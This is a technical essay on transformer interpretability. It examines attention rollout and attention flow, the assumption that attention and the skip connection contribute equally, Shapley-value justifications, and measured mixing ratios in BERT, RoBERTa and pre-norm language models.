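On blank-out in the final layer, both rules score far above raw attention, and their scores are nearly equal (0.71 and 0.70). Abnar and Zuidema conclude that flow is more reliable than rollout, but the support for this comes from the gradient results and the middle layers.

The first column complicates this result. Raw attention in layer 1 combines no layers, yet it matches blank-out almost as well as either full rule does and nearly equals rollout on gradients. Adding the identity in that layer cuts the blank-out correlation from 0.69 to 0.32. For the CLS row, this step halves every other token's score and adds one half to CLS's own. The other tokens stay in the same order, so the whole drop must come from CLS moving to the top of the ranking. A single token can lower the correlation that much on short inputs. In a list of ten,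 moving one token from last place to first lowers a perfect correlation to 0.45.

Results on a standard pretrained model were much weaker. Abnar and Zuidema used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset. They compared the scores only with gradients, using 100 sentences. The final-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with standard deviations of about 0.2. The difference between rollout and flow is too small to show that either matches the gradients better, and none of the three methods matches them closely.

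Abnar (2020) also gives two examples in which a 24-layer BERT fills in a missing pronoun. In "Mary convinced John of ___ love", BERT prefers "her", and only flow gives more weight to "Mary" than to "John". Abnar suggests that rollout goes wrong here because multiplication exaggerates the differences between tokens. In the other example, about an author and Sara, rollout and flow agree. One sentence is weak evidence for preferring flow, and the test is whether the scores match a reader's expectations.

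### The Shapley value argument

A more theoretical case for flow comes from Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Let $v(S)$ be the payoff that a group $S$ can achieve, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. Imagine the $n$ players joining one at a time in some order $R$, and let $P_i^R$ be the players who join before player $i$. Player $i$'s value is the average amount it adds over all possible orders:

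$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_R \big[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\big]$$

The Shapley value is the only division of the full payoff that gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, treats interchangeable players equally, and, when two games are combined, gives each player the sum of their shares in the separate games. Researchers find these properties attractive in an attribution. Blank-out lacks them because it measures only what a token adds when it joins last. It can therefore miss two words that carry the same clue, whereas the Shapley value gives both a positive score.

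In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's game, the players are tokens from a single layer, such as the input, and a group's payoff is the total flow through its players. They claim that each token's Shapley value is its outflow. In their proof, they compute the maximum flow once, on the whole graph. Blocking token $i$ then removes exactly the flow through $i$. They argue that the other outflows don't change, because tokens in the same layer have no edges between them. Token $i$ therefore adds its outflow to the payoff whatever order the players join in, so its average contribution, which is its Shapley value, equals its outflow. The argument doesn't extend to players from different layers, because it would count the same flow more than once.

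They also argue that attention weights can't be Shapley values. Each attending token distributes a total weight of one, so under their payoff it adds exactly one to the value of any group it joins, no matter how much attention it receives. They say a simple extension of this proof shows the same for rollout.

*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) identifies a gap in the proof that attention flows are Shapley values. Tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to the same node, but only 0.5 can leave it. Either token alone supports a flow of 0.5, and both together support no more, so whichever is added second contributes nothing. Each token's Shapley value is therefore 0.25, but a maximum flow algorithm may send everything through one token and give the other zero.

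Metzger and colleagues repair the result by computing a separate maximum flow for each token, as in the table above, and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. They acknowledge that this makes the connection to Shapley values trivial. Any list of scores is a set of Shapley values if the payoff is their sum. In the competing-token case, this payoff is 1, twice what the network can carry.

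One could instead keep a single flow for all the tokens and define the payoff by what passes through each of them. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht object that this doesn't give definite scores, because a network can have infinitely many maximum flows. In the three-token example, a joint flow from the first token to all three inputs has a maximum of 1, but the first input's part of it can be anything from 0.15 to 0.70. To choose one solution, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty that grows without limit as the flow on an edge approaches zero or its capacity. This makes the answer unique, but their Shapley proof still treats the tokens' outflows as fixed amounts that add up.

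Rollout's scores are also a joint maximum flow. The probabilities of its random walk satisfy conservation, never exceed an edge's capacity, and deliver a total of 1, which is the most that can leave the source. If the outflows of one maximum flow count as Shapley values, so do rollout's scores, and the contrast that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw between rollout and attention flow disappears. When one reads scores from a single position such as CLS, the total flow is 1 for every input, so it can't reflect the model's confidence, although they suggest it does.

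None of this justifies equal weighting. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take the capacities as given and never discuss skip connections. Metzger and colleagues mention the half-weighted matrix as an option but offer no argument for it, and Azarkhalili and Libbrecht leave out the identity matrix. Under the separate-flow definition, the scores at $\alpha = \tfrac12$ and at $\alpha = 1$ are both valid Shapley values, even though they rank the tokens differently.

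### Later uses and criticism

*Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) traced attention flow in translation models from the decoder, which writes the translation, to the words of the source sentence. Metzger and colleagues extended the method to models that generate text. To correct for the different number of paths from each position, they scaled the scores so that every token would get the same score if all attention weights were equal. The first token still contributed the most in GPT-2 and a dialogue model, whatever the text.

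One of their examples is evidence against using flow as an explanation. Adding a smiling emoji to "John is a good killer" raised a sentiment classifier's probability for "positive" from 0.8% to 59%. "Killer" still had the highest flow score of the ordinary words, and the emoji's score was low, although some individual heads sent all their flow to the emoji.

Attention flow does better at predicting where people look. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) compared it with eye-tracking records from 12 readers. On 48 sentences read without a special task, BERT's flow scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the time people spent on each word, compared with 0.12 for average last-layer attention. These correlations measure only how closely the scores resemble human reading.

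When Brandl and colleagues fed words to BERT in order of importance, it recovered the correct answer faster using scores from small networks trained from scratch than using flow scores from any transformer, including BERT itself. They suggest that flow may do worse because it spreads importance over too many words. On the sentiment sentences, flow scores had an average entropy, a measure of spread, of 3.57 bits, compared with 4.09 for perfectly even scores.

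*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that maximum flow measures how much could travel along a route rather than how much arrives. Capacities also can't be negative, so the rule cannot represent one contribution cancelling another. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) keeps flow conservation but does not maximize the flow. It reweights a language model's attention graph so that all the flow ends at the answer, then uses the amount passing through each token to decide which tokens to reinforce in training.

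## Whether equal weighting can be justified

Abnar and Zuidema get from a transformer layer to equal weighting in two lines of algebra. They don't argue separately that attention and the skip connection contribute equally to a trained layer. An argument that they do would need four premises:

1. The value and output projections act like the identity matrix, so attention delivers a weighted average of the tokens' own vectors.
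2. Attention's output is therefore as large as the skip vector (the token's old vector) and points the same way.
3. Normalisation and the feed-forward network don't change the two shares.
4. The same share fits every token, layer and model.

If all four hold, the attention share $\alpha$ is one half everywhere.

### Where the half comes from

Suppose that the value and output projections together just multiply every vector by a number $g$, the gain. The layer's output before normalisation is then

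$$X + gAX = (I + gA)X$$

Each row of $I + gA$ sums to $1 + g$. Dividing by that sum gives

$$\frac{1}{1+g}(I + gA) = (1-\alpha)I + \alpha A, \qquad \alpha = \frac{g}{1+g}$$

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) uses this formula to model how untrained language models treat early, middle and late tokens. A gain of 1 makes $\alpha$ 0.5, a gain of 0.25 makes it 0.2, and a gain of 4 makes it 0.8. Equal weighting therefore assumes a gain of 1, meaning that the projections act like the identity. Rollout makes this assumption when it leaves out the projections, before it divides by two.

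### Do the projections act like the identity?

A single head can't copy a token's whole vector, because in BERT-base it passes on at most a 64-dimensional part of it. Twelve heads could together copy the whole vector if each copied a different part, but averaging their attention matrices would then be exact only if all the heads had the same attention weights. If one head attends to "key" and another to "cabinets", the position receives a part of each vector rather than a mixture of the two whole vectors.

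Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) give some evidence from trained models in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. On 500 film-review sentences, the vectors leaving the attention block pointed in nearly the same direction (average cosine similarities were close to 1). The vectors that individual tokens contributed to those outputs were much less aligned, and in the first layers they were almost randomly spread. Identity projections would have kept the alignment. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the projections, because the contributed vectors also include the rescaling from layer normalisation and leave out the learned biases.

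Some designs aim for the identity. *Robust Filter Attention* (2025) treats attention as an estimate of each token's underlying state and predicts that the two projections will roughly undo each other by the end of training. It also describes a variant that builds this in, although its experiments use the ordinary skip connection. In the variant, the layer adds the difference between attention's average and the token's own value. Ignoring the design's other changes to attention, exact identity projections would then give $X + (AX - X) = AX$, an attention share of one. The identity therefore gives an attention share of one half only if the layer adds attention's whole output, as standard transformers do.

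### Are the two vectors equal in size and direction?

Even with perfect projections, attention's output can be shorter than the skip vector, because an average of equally long vectors is shorter than they are unless they all point the same way. If a token spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens whose vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another, the average is only a tenth as long as each of them. Attention's output reliably matches the skip vector only when the attended tokens have almost the same vector as the token attending to them, and mixing then changes very little.

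Rollout avoids this problem by counting only the coefficients, which add up to one for each route, and ignoring the vectors' lengths. It therefore counts the two routes as equal even if one vector is ten times as long as the other.

In a large language model, attention's output and the residual stream are far from equal in length. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran ten maths problems through Llama 3.1 70B, a pre-norm model with 80 layers. Attention's output shrank sharply relative to the residual stream around the middle of the model, and sublayer contributions grew again only in the last few layers. This is partly because the stream grows as each sublayer adds to it, while normalising the inputs keeps new outputs at about the same size, at least before training. If the embedding and every sublayer output had length 1 and were all at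 right angles to each other, the stream would have length 9 after 80 sublayers, and the next attention output would be a ninth as long.

The direction of the layers' contributions relative to the stream also changes with depth. Their cosine similarity with the stream was near zero at the start, mostly positive for a short stretch, largely negative through the rest of the first half, and positive after that. Csordás and colleagues interpret negative values as layers erasing information from the stream. A share between zero and one can't represent erasure. The formula above would need a negative gain, and at $g = -1$ the rows of $I - A$ sum to zero, so they can't be normalized.

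### Normalisation and the feed-forward network

In a post-norm model, layer normalisation divides both parts of the sum by the same standard deviation, which doesn't change their ratio. But it also subtracts each part's mean and multiplies the entries by a learned vector, which can shrink one part more than the other. In BERT-base, Kobayashi and colleagues found that normalisation lowered the average context-mixing ratio (the measured share that comes from other tokens) from 22.3% to 18.8%.

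Pre-norm models have a bigger problem, because normalisation affects only attention's side of the sum. It divides each vector by its standard deviation $s$ before the projections, while the skip connection leaves the vector unscaled. With identity projections, no learned rescaling and entries that average zero, the gain is $1/s$, so a standard deviation of 4 gives an attention share of 0.2. The share is one half only when $s$ is 1, and it falls as the vectors grow from layer to layer.

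The feed-forward network can completely hide a token's influence. Suppose one of its units receives 2 from the skip vector and −3 from attention. The total is −1, so the unit outputs 0, whereas it would have output 2 without attention. No way of dividing the 0 into two shares shows this effect of attention.

An experiment in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* suggests that leaving out the feed-forward network matters in practice. The test sentences have a masked word whose form depends on one other word, such as "The pictures of Martha [mask] not disgust Anne", where "pictures" calls for "do". BERT chose the right form 96% of the time. A score covering attention, the skip connection and the first normalisation made it look as if BERT hardly used the deciding words. A second score did identify them. It sets one token's value vectors to zero and measures how much the layer's final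 output changes, so it also covers the feed-forward network. The two scores differ in other ways, so the feed-forward network may not explain the whole gap. Still, a share measured at the attention block could understate how much the context matters by the end of the layer.

### One share for every token, layer and model

Llama's mid-model drop is hard to reconcile with a constant share. In BERT-base, the context-mixing ratio ranges from 1.3% to 61.3% across tokens and layers. Rollout lets this ratio vary somewhat, because a token that attends to itself takes less from others, but caps it at 50%.

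Some new models don't have a fixed skip connection. Attention Residuals, a design from 2026, replaces the residual stream's plain sum with a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter language model that uses this design. For each token, the model computes weights over the outputs of earlier groups of four transformer blocks and a running sum for the current group. Adding $I$ to $A$ does not describe such a model accurately for any $\alpha$, because a layer can draw directly on several earlier points in the network, in proportions that vary by token.

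### What changes when α changes

With an attention share $\alpha$ in every layer, rollout becomes the product of $(1-\alpha)I + \alpha A_l$ over the layers. It expands into the same $2^L$ routes as before, one for every subset $S$ of the $L$ layers, but their weights now depend on $\alpha$:

$$\prod_{l}\big[(1-\alpha)I + \alpha A_l\big] = \sum_{S} \alpha^{|S|}(1-\alpha)^{L-|S|}A_S$$

Here $A_S$ is the product of the attention matrices for the layers in $S$. Paths with $k$ attention steps have a total weight of

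$$\binom{L}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{L-k}$$

This is the binomial distribution of the number of heads in $L$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\alpha$. The average path has $\alpha L$ attention steps, and the direct path, which uses the skip connection in every layer, has weight $(1-\alpha)^L$.

For a comparison, take $\alpha = 0.19$, which roughly reproduces the average mixing ratio in BERT-base. The share and the ratio aren't quite the same thing, because the ratio doesn't count a token's attention to itself as mixing. But BERT-base tokens give only about 3% of their attention to themselves on average, so the difference is small. With 12 layers:

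| | α = 0.5 | α = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attention steps | 6 | 2.3 |
| Weight of the direct path | 0.02% | 8% |
| Weight of paths with at most three attention steps | 7% | 82% |

Over 12 layers, an attention share of 0.5 per layer gives an average of 6 attention steps, while a share of 0.19 gives about 2.3. The average also depends on the number of layers, so a model with 80 layers would need a share of about 0.03 to keep it at 2.3.

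*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the share varies by layer, the average number of steps is the sum of the shares. It also points out that counting steps isn't enough when the attention matrices differ, because it matters which layers the steps are in.

In the three-token example, $\alpha = 0.2$ turns the first layer into

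$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.84 & 0.12 & 0.04 \\ 0.02 & 0.96 & 0.02 \\ 0.04 & 0.09 & 0.87 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the first token's row in layer 2 into $(0.82,\ 0.04,\ 0.14)$. Their product is $(0.695,\ 0.149,\ 0.155)$, compared with $(0.370,\ 0.334,\ 0.296)$ at one half. The first token's lead is now huge, and the second and third tokens have swapped places.

The second and third tokens swap places because their credit comes from paths of different lengths. The third gets most of its credit from a single attention step in layer 2, where its weight is 0.7. The second gets more credit than the third from paths that use attention in both layers, and lowering attention's share makes those paths count for less. With only one layer, changing $\alpha$ could not make them swap.

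The second token ranks above the third only if $\alpha$ is above 0.286, and it also ranks above the first if $\alpha$ is above 0.527. Rollout's ranking in this example therefore holds only when $\alpha$ is between these two values, and the upper limit is very close to the 0.5 that equal weighting uses.

### The case for keeping one half

Abnar and Zuidema say they deliberately kept to simple ideas that need only attention weights and work with any task or architecture that uses self-attention. They offer the scores as a tool for visualisation and debugging. Someone with only saved attention maps can still compute rollout, and two people with the same maps will get the same result. But a program that can record a model's attention maps can usually record its vectors too, so these advantages justify rollout better as a quick first look than as the final analysis.

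One could also call one half a neutral default, the natural choice for someone with no idea which route matters more. It is neutral for a single layer, but it leads to a very confident claim about the whole stack, that the direct path in a 12-layer model carries 0.02% of the weight. Someone who really had no idea could average the results over every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The direct path would then get

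$$\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)^{12}\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{13}$$

or about 7.7%. Every other number of attention steps would also get one thirteenth. Ignorance about $\alpha$ isn't the same as setting it to one half.

Equal weighting can be defended more modestly, without claiming that the scores explain the model's output. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, keep $\tfrac12(I + A)$ but use it only to describe how attention passes information between tokens. They say that, because of what rollout omits, the scores are not faithful attributions of the complete model. Their transformers predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, with one token per measurement. Rollout's ranking of the measurements agreed with a gradient-based ranking for some of the top variables but only weakly overall, which is consistent with their view.

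This avoids the four premises, because it makes no claim about how much each route contributes to the output. But the scores still depend on the weight given to $I$, which doesn't come from the attention maps. If a finding about attention changes when $\alpha$ goes from 0.5 to 0.2, it partly reflects the choice of $\alpha$. Recomputing the product with a few different values of $\alpha$ takes very little computation and would show which findings hold across them.

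Critics mostly object to the stronger use of equal weighting, as an attribution. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* calls equal contribution an "unjustified assumption", and Ferrando and colleagues list it as a drawback of rollout. They are right about attribution, because the projections aren't the identity, the two vectors differ in length, and the balance changes across tokens and layers. A weight of one half may work well for a particular model, but only tests on that model can show that.

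### What a principled share would have to satisfy

A better share has to come from the vectors in the model. Herasimchyk and colleagues compute one for each layer. If $x$ is the skip vector and $a$ is attention's output, their formula is

$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert x+a\rVert + \lVert a\rVert - \lVert x\rVert}{2\,\lVert x+a\rVert}$$

with the lengths taken over all tokens together. This is attention's Shapley value in a game with two players, where the payoff is the length of their sum. Attention adds $\lVert a\rVert$ if it joins first and $\lVert x+a\rVert - \lVert x\rVert$ if it joins second. The formula averages the two and divides by the total. When $a$ is simply $g$ times $x$, it gives $g/(1+g)$, as it should.

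It also accounts for direction. If $x$ is four times as long as $a$, the share is 0.2 when the two vectors point the same way, 0.14 when they are at right angles and 0 when they point in opposite directions. The 0 is debatable, even though it follows from the measure, because attention has shortened the vector by a quarter.

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested three choices for the skip connection's share on ten language models with 28 to 80 layers. They compared each rollout with the average influence of each position in a 256-token text, measured with gradients. The error was the average distance the rollout's influence would have to move to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the text's length. Ignoring the skip connection gave an error of 0.62. In models this deep, equal weighting lowered it only to 0.60, while the measured shares lowered it to 0.09.

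These results concern average influence by position, not attributions for particular words, and they rely on simplified attention matrices. The gap was also much smaller in some models on longer texts. With 2,048 tokens, the error for the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model was 0.15 with equal weighting and 0.14 with measured shares.

Measuring the vectors doesn't produce a single correct answer, however. The simpler formula $\lVert a\rVert / (\lVert x\rVert + \lVert a\rVert)$ ignores direction. Its average error on the 256-token texts was 0.24, against 0.10 for the Shapley formula, yet it did better on three of the ten models. Both formulas give one share per layer, regardless of the token or the prediction being explained. *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation* (2023) instead weights the two routes by the gradient of the output multiplied by the activations,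 so the same layer can have different shares for the predictions "dog" and "cat".

A principled share for the skip connection should also change when the balance between it and attention changes. In *Residual Dominance as a Structural Account of Last-Item Reliance*, Kozaki, Sakurai and colleagues (2026) changed the strength of the skip connection, without retraining, in transformers that recommend a person's next item from a list of earlier ones. Weakening it increased mixing between items and made the models rely less on the most recent one. Rollout would give the skip connection a share of one half in every version.

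Herasimchyk and colleagues used a similar change to test their formula. They predicted how multiplying attention's output by 0.8 or 1.2 would shift influence at the beginning and end of the text, then tested this in six language models. The shifts were in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons, but they were generally smaller than predicted, and four were too small to distinguish from zero.

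Weights that the model computes itself need the same kind of test. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) examines a model with Attention Residuals, which show how much each layer draws on each earlier source. The researchers blocked groups of sources one at a time, and blocking one group that had carried a good deal of the weight had no detectable effect.

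## How much attention and the skip connection each contribute

To measure how much attention and the skip connection each contribute in a trained layer, one has to compare the vectors they produce. Kobayashi and colleagues do this by writing the output at each position as a sum of vectors, one for each token entering the layer. Their analysis covers the attention block, which consists of attention, the skip connection and, in a post-norm model, the layer normalisation after them.

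### One vector per token

Before a head weights a token's vector $x$, it turns it into $f^h(x) = (xW_V^h + b_V^h)W_O^h$, where $b_V^h$ is a learned bias. The sum that enters normalisation at position $i$ is then

$$y = x_i + \sum_j \sum_h A^h_{ij}\, f^h(x_j)$$

Token $j$ contributes the vector $y_j = \sum_h A^h_{ij} f^h(x_j)$. Token $i$'s own vector, $y_i$, also includes $x_i$, which arrives through the skip connection.

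Normalisation is harder to split, because the standard deviation of a sum isn't the sum of the standard deviations. Means do add up, however. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore divide every piece by the standard deviation of the whole sum, $s(y)$, and distribute the rest:

$$\text{LN}(y) = \sum_j g(y_j) + \beta, \qquad g(y_j) = \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

The pieces and $\beta$ add up exactly to the block's output. But a piece isn't the same as the effect of removing its token, because removing $y_j$ would change the standard deviation, and with it the length of every other piece.

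The context-mixing ratio compares the combined vector from the other tokens with the vector from the token itself:

$$r_i = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_{j \ne i} g(y_j) \big\rVert}{\big\lVert \sum_{j \ne i} g(y_j) \big\rVert + \lVert g(y_i) \rVert}$$

The ratio leaves out $\beta$, which does not come from any token. If $r_i$ is 0.2, the context vector is a quarter as long as the token's own vector.

The attention share $\alpha$ divides a layer by route, while $r$ divides it by token, so a token's attention to itself counts only towards $\alpha$. Under rollout's simplifications, token $i$ takes $\alpha A_{ij}$ from each other token $j$, so

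$$r_i = \alpha\,(1 - A_{ii})$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $A_{ii} = 0.2$, the ratio is 0.4. The ratio is zero for any $\alpha$ when a token attends only to itself, as the first token in a left-to-right model always does. A low ratio can therefore mean either that attention adds little or that it mostly adds the token's own content.

### Measurements in BERT and RoBERTa

The study covered 32 masked language models, which learn by guessing hidden words: BERT in several sizes, 25 versions of BERT-base with different random seeds, and RoBERTa in two sizes. The texts came from Wikipedia, film reviews, news articles and a collection of sentence pairs. For comparison, the researchers also computed the ratio from attention alone and with rollout's equal weighting. These are the averages on Wikipedia:

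| What the ratio is based on | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention vectors only | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights and the identity matrix, half each | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Attention vectors and the skip connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, after layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The ratio is almost one half under equal weighting but below one fifth when calculated from the measured vectors. The skip connection accounts for most of the difference between the vector-based rows. The ratio also varied little across texts and training runs. BERT-base's average stayed between 18.3% and 18.8% on all four datasets, and the 25 versions averaged 17.5% on Wikipedia, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

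Dividing $r$ by the proportion of attention that goes to other tokens estimates the attention share. For BERT-base, this share is the 0.19 used earlier, or 0.188/0.852 = 0.22 using vector lengths instead of attention weights. Both estimates are rough because they use averages and treat lengths as additive, but they are well below 0.5. The scores in *GlobEnc* (2022) did better when it combined layers using measured ratios than when it used a fixed ratio of about one half, and the fixed ratio did better than ignoring the skip connection.

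The averages hide large differences between tokens. In BERT-large the mean is 14.9%, but the highest single value is 86.6%. Some of the variation follows a pattern:

- The ratio tends to fall with depth. Its rank correlation with layer number is −0.67 in BERT-base and −0.98 in RoBERTa-base.
- In the middle and later layers of BERT-base, mask tokens have ratios of 19 to 30%, compared with 15 to 20% overall. This makes sense, because BERT has to fill them in from context.
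- Frequent words in BERT-base take in more context than rare ones. The pattern is stronger in BERT-large but reverses in BERT-tiny.
- CLS mixes most in the last or second-to-last layer of most BERT models, but in the first layer of BERT-large and both RoBERTa models.

Using a single share for all layers would therefore overstate CLS's mixing in some layers and understate it in others. However, the measurements come from pretrained models, and training BERT as a classifier could change that mixing.

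Models with more layers tend to mix less in each layer. The average mixing ratio is 37.3% in the two-layer BERT-tiny, 27.2% in the four-layer BERT-small and 14.9% in the 24-layer BERT-large. Summed over all layers, the ratios come to about 0.7 for BERT-tiny and 3.6 for BERT-large, roughly a fivefold increase for twelve times as many layers. RoBERTa doesn't follow this trend. RoBERTa-large has twice as many layers as RoBERTa-base but a higher average ratio, 19.7% compared with 16.2%.

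Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons why attention's output is so short. First, the value and output matrices shrink vectors, by an estimated average factor of 0.88 in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large, assuming that all the heads in a layer share the same attention weights. In BERT-tiny the matrices enlarge vectors by a factor of 1.86, which fits its higher ratio. Second, attention tends to give large weights to frequent tokens whose transformed vectors are short.

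The shrinking can't explain much by itself, since a gain of 0.88 would give an attention share of 0.47, not 0.2. RoBERTa-base is even harder to explain this way, because its mixing ratio is lower than BERT-base's even though its matrices enlarge vectors by a factor of 1.30. Most of the shortening in RoBERTa-base probably happens when attention averages the vectors, because attention gives more weight to short vectors or because the vectors partly cancel.

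### What a vector's length leaves out

Suppose that a token's own vector has length 4 and the context vector has length 3. The ratio $r$ is 3/7, or 43%, whichever way the two vectors point. The output has length 7 if they point the same way, 5 if they are at right angles, and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Unlike $r$, the Shapley formula of Herasimchyk and colleagues gives different values in these cases.

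Vectors from different context tokens can also cancel one another, which $r$ accounts for by using the length of their sum. A method that scores tokens individually has to measure each vector's length separately, and those lengths can add up to far more. For example, if 100 other tokens each contribute a vector of length 0.1, all at right angles, their sum has length 1. If the token's own vector has length 4, the ratio is 20%. The separate lengths total 10, which would put the context's share at 71% and make the same layer look mostly mixed instead of mostly preserved.

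A short vector can also have a large effect on the answer. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B. The layers in the second half of the model write relatively short vectors, and skipping one had little influence on what the layers above it computed. Yet these layers mattered as much to the model's predictions as the earlier ones. When the researchers skipped a late layer only at earlier positions in the text, predictions at later positions barely changed, except when the skipped layer was one of the few at the very top. A measure based on vector length would not show how much the late layers mattered to the current prediction or how little most of them mattered to later ones.

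### Pre-norm models and the growing stream

Kobayashi and colleagues' decomposition carries over from BERT to pre-norm models with a small change, because attention there receives normalised vectors:

$$z_i = x_i + \sum_j \sum_h A^h_{ij}\, f^h\big(\text{LN}(x_j)\big)$$

One can measure the contributions of attention and the skip connection where the two are added, or carry them through the normalisation that precedes the feed-forward network. *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times* (2022) carries them through the normalisation in GPT-2, a pre-norm model, and uses the results to help predict how long people take to read each word. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extends the analysis to the feed-forward network in both masked and left-to-right models, and finds that this network also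 changes how much context a vector carries.

The residual stream of a pre-norm model grows because of how vector lengths add up. Adding an update $a$ to a stream vector $x$ gives

$$\lVert x + a \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + \lVert a \rVert^2 + 2\, x \cdot a$$

An update lengthens the stream unless it points far enough against it. An update at right angles adds length, and one that points the same way adds more. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, consider it unlikely that a long series of updates would consistently oppose the stream enough to keep it from growing. In their experiments, the streams of standard models reached up to 120 times the length of those in an alternative design that controls the size of each update.

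To see what growth can do to the attention share, let the embedding and every sublayer's output again have length 1, and define the share as the length of attention's output divided by that length plus the length of the stream it joins. With two sublayers per layer, the shares are:

| Layer | Outputs at right angles | Outputs in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
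| 40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 80 | 0.07 | 0.006 |

Rollout's attention share of one half is right for the first layer and too high for all the others. Summing the shares over 12 layers gives an average of 3.1 attention steps per path in the right-angle case and 1.6 in the same-direction case, compared with 6 under rollout.

Trained models don't follow either column exactly, because later layers can learn to write longer vectors. The Kimi Team at Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, found that later blocks produced larger outputs in a standard pre-norm model with 27 transformer blocks. But most training penalises large weights, which limits how far later layers can compensate. Csordás and colleagues report that Llama's outputs stayed fairly steady relative to the stream until the drop in the middle of the model. A constant share, not necessarily one half, might therefore approximate the first half of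 Llama fairly well but the whole model poorly.

Figliolia and Millidge also explain why the share should differ between tokens in the same layer. Normalisation removes each token's stream length before attention runs, so attention's output can't scale with that length. Two tokens with similar normalised vectors can get similar updates even if one stream is ten times as long as the other. The update then changes the longer stream much less relative to its length.

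Normalisation also makes direction more important than length. In a pre-norm model, the next sublayer receives the stream after normalisation, which removes its length. An update that points exactly along the stream therefore changes almost nothing in that sublayer's input, even though it counts in full towards a ratio of lengths. In the earlier example, adding a vector of length 3 to one of length 4 turns the longer vector by 37 degrees if the two are at right angles, but not at all if they point the same way. The parallel update does lengthen the stream, though, which weakens every later update.

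Earlier information doesn't necessarily become harder to recover as the vectors in the residual stream grow longer. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trained simple probes to find the grammatical links between words from the residual stream of a pre-norm model. The best probe found 77.6% of the links from the raw vectors and 77.4% from normalised ones. Differences above 1.5 points appeared only in the deepest layers, where the vectors' length rises sharply.

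### LayerScale and other weighted sums

Some designs change the balance between attention and the skip connection directly. LayerScale, which Touvron and colleagues introduced for deep image transformers in 2021, multiplies each entry of a sublayer's output by a learned number before adding it to the stream:

$$z_i = x_i + \lambda \odot \text{ATTN}_i\big(\text{LN}(X)\big)$$

If every entry of $\lambda$ is 0.1 and attention's output would otherwise match the skip vector, the attention share is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. The attention maps don't reflect this scaling, so rollout would produce the same scores from the same maps if $\lambda$ were 1. To include $\lambda$ in the norm-based decomposition, one can multiply each column of the output matrix by the matching entry of $\lambda$ and proceed as before. If the entries of $\lambda$ differ, each dimension of the vector has its own balance, and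 a single $\alpha$ can only be an average.

Kobayashi and colleagues, Csordás and colleagues, and Figliolia and Millidge all measured language models, so researchers can't use their numbers to set the shares of attention and the skip connection in a vision transformer, with or without LayerScale. This is a practical problem because rollout is used most often on image models.

*Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) lists several other ways to weight the sum. DeepNorm multiplies the skip vector by a fixed constant before normalising. Highway networks, which are older than transformers, use a learned gate $g$ and compute $(1-g)\,x + g\,f(x)$. If an attention layer used such a gate with one value per token, and its projections acted like the identity, $g$ would equal the attention share $\alpha$ in $(1-\alpha)I + \alpha A$. Standard transformers have no such gate, so one has to estimate the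 share from the vectors.

### Attention Residuals

All the designs above still build each layer's input from the stream just below it. Attention Residuals don't. Let $v_0$ be a token's embedding and $v_i$ the output of sublayer $i$ at the same position. Instead of the plain sum $v_0 + v_1 + \dots + v_{l-1}$, sublayer $l$ receives a weighted average:

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} m_{li}\, v_i, \qquad m_{li} = \frac{\exp(q_l \cdot \bar v_i)}{\sum_{k<l} \exp(q_l \cdot \bar v_k)}$$

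Here $\bar v_i$ is $v_i$ rescaled to a standard size, and $q_l$ is a learned query for sublayer $l$. This is attention over depth instead of over tokens. The query is the same for every input, but the outputs it scores vary, so each token gets its own depth weights $m_{li}$. All queries start at zero, so the input is a plain average at the start of training.

Keeping every output takes a lot of memory in large training runs, so the Kimi Team also developed the block version described earlier, which applies depth weights to the embedding and to the summed output of each group of consecutive sublayers. In their experiments, this version matched a standard model trained with 1.25 times as much compute. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot then used it in Kimi K3, whose weights it released on 27 July 2026. K3 has 93 layers in eight blocks, so each sublayer draws on at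 most nine sources.

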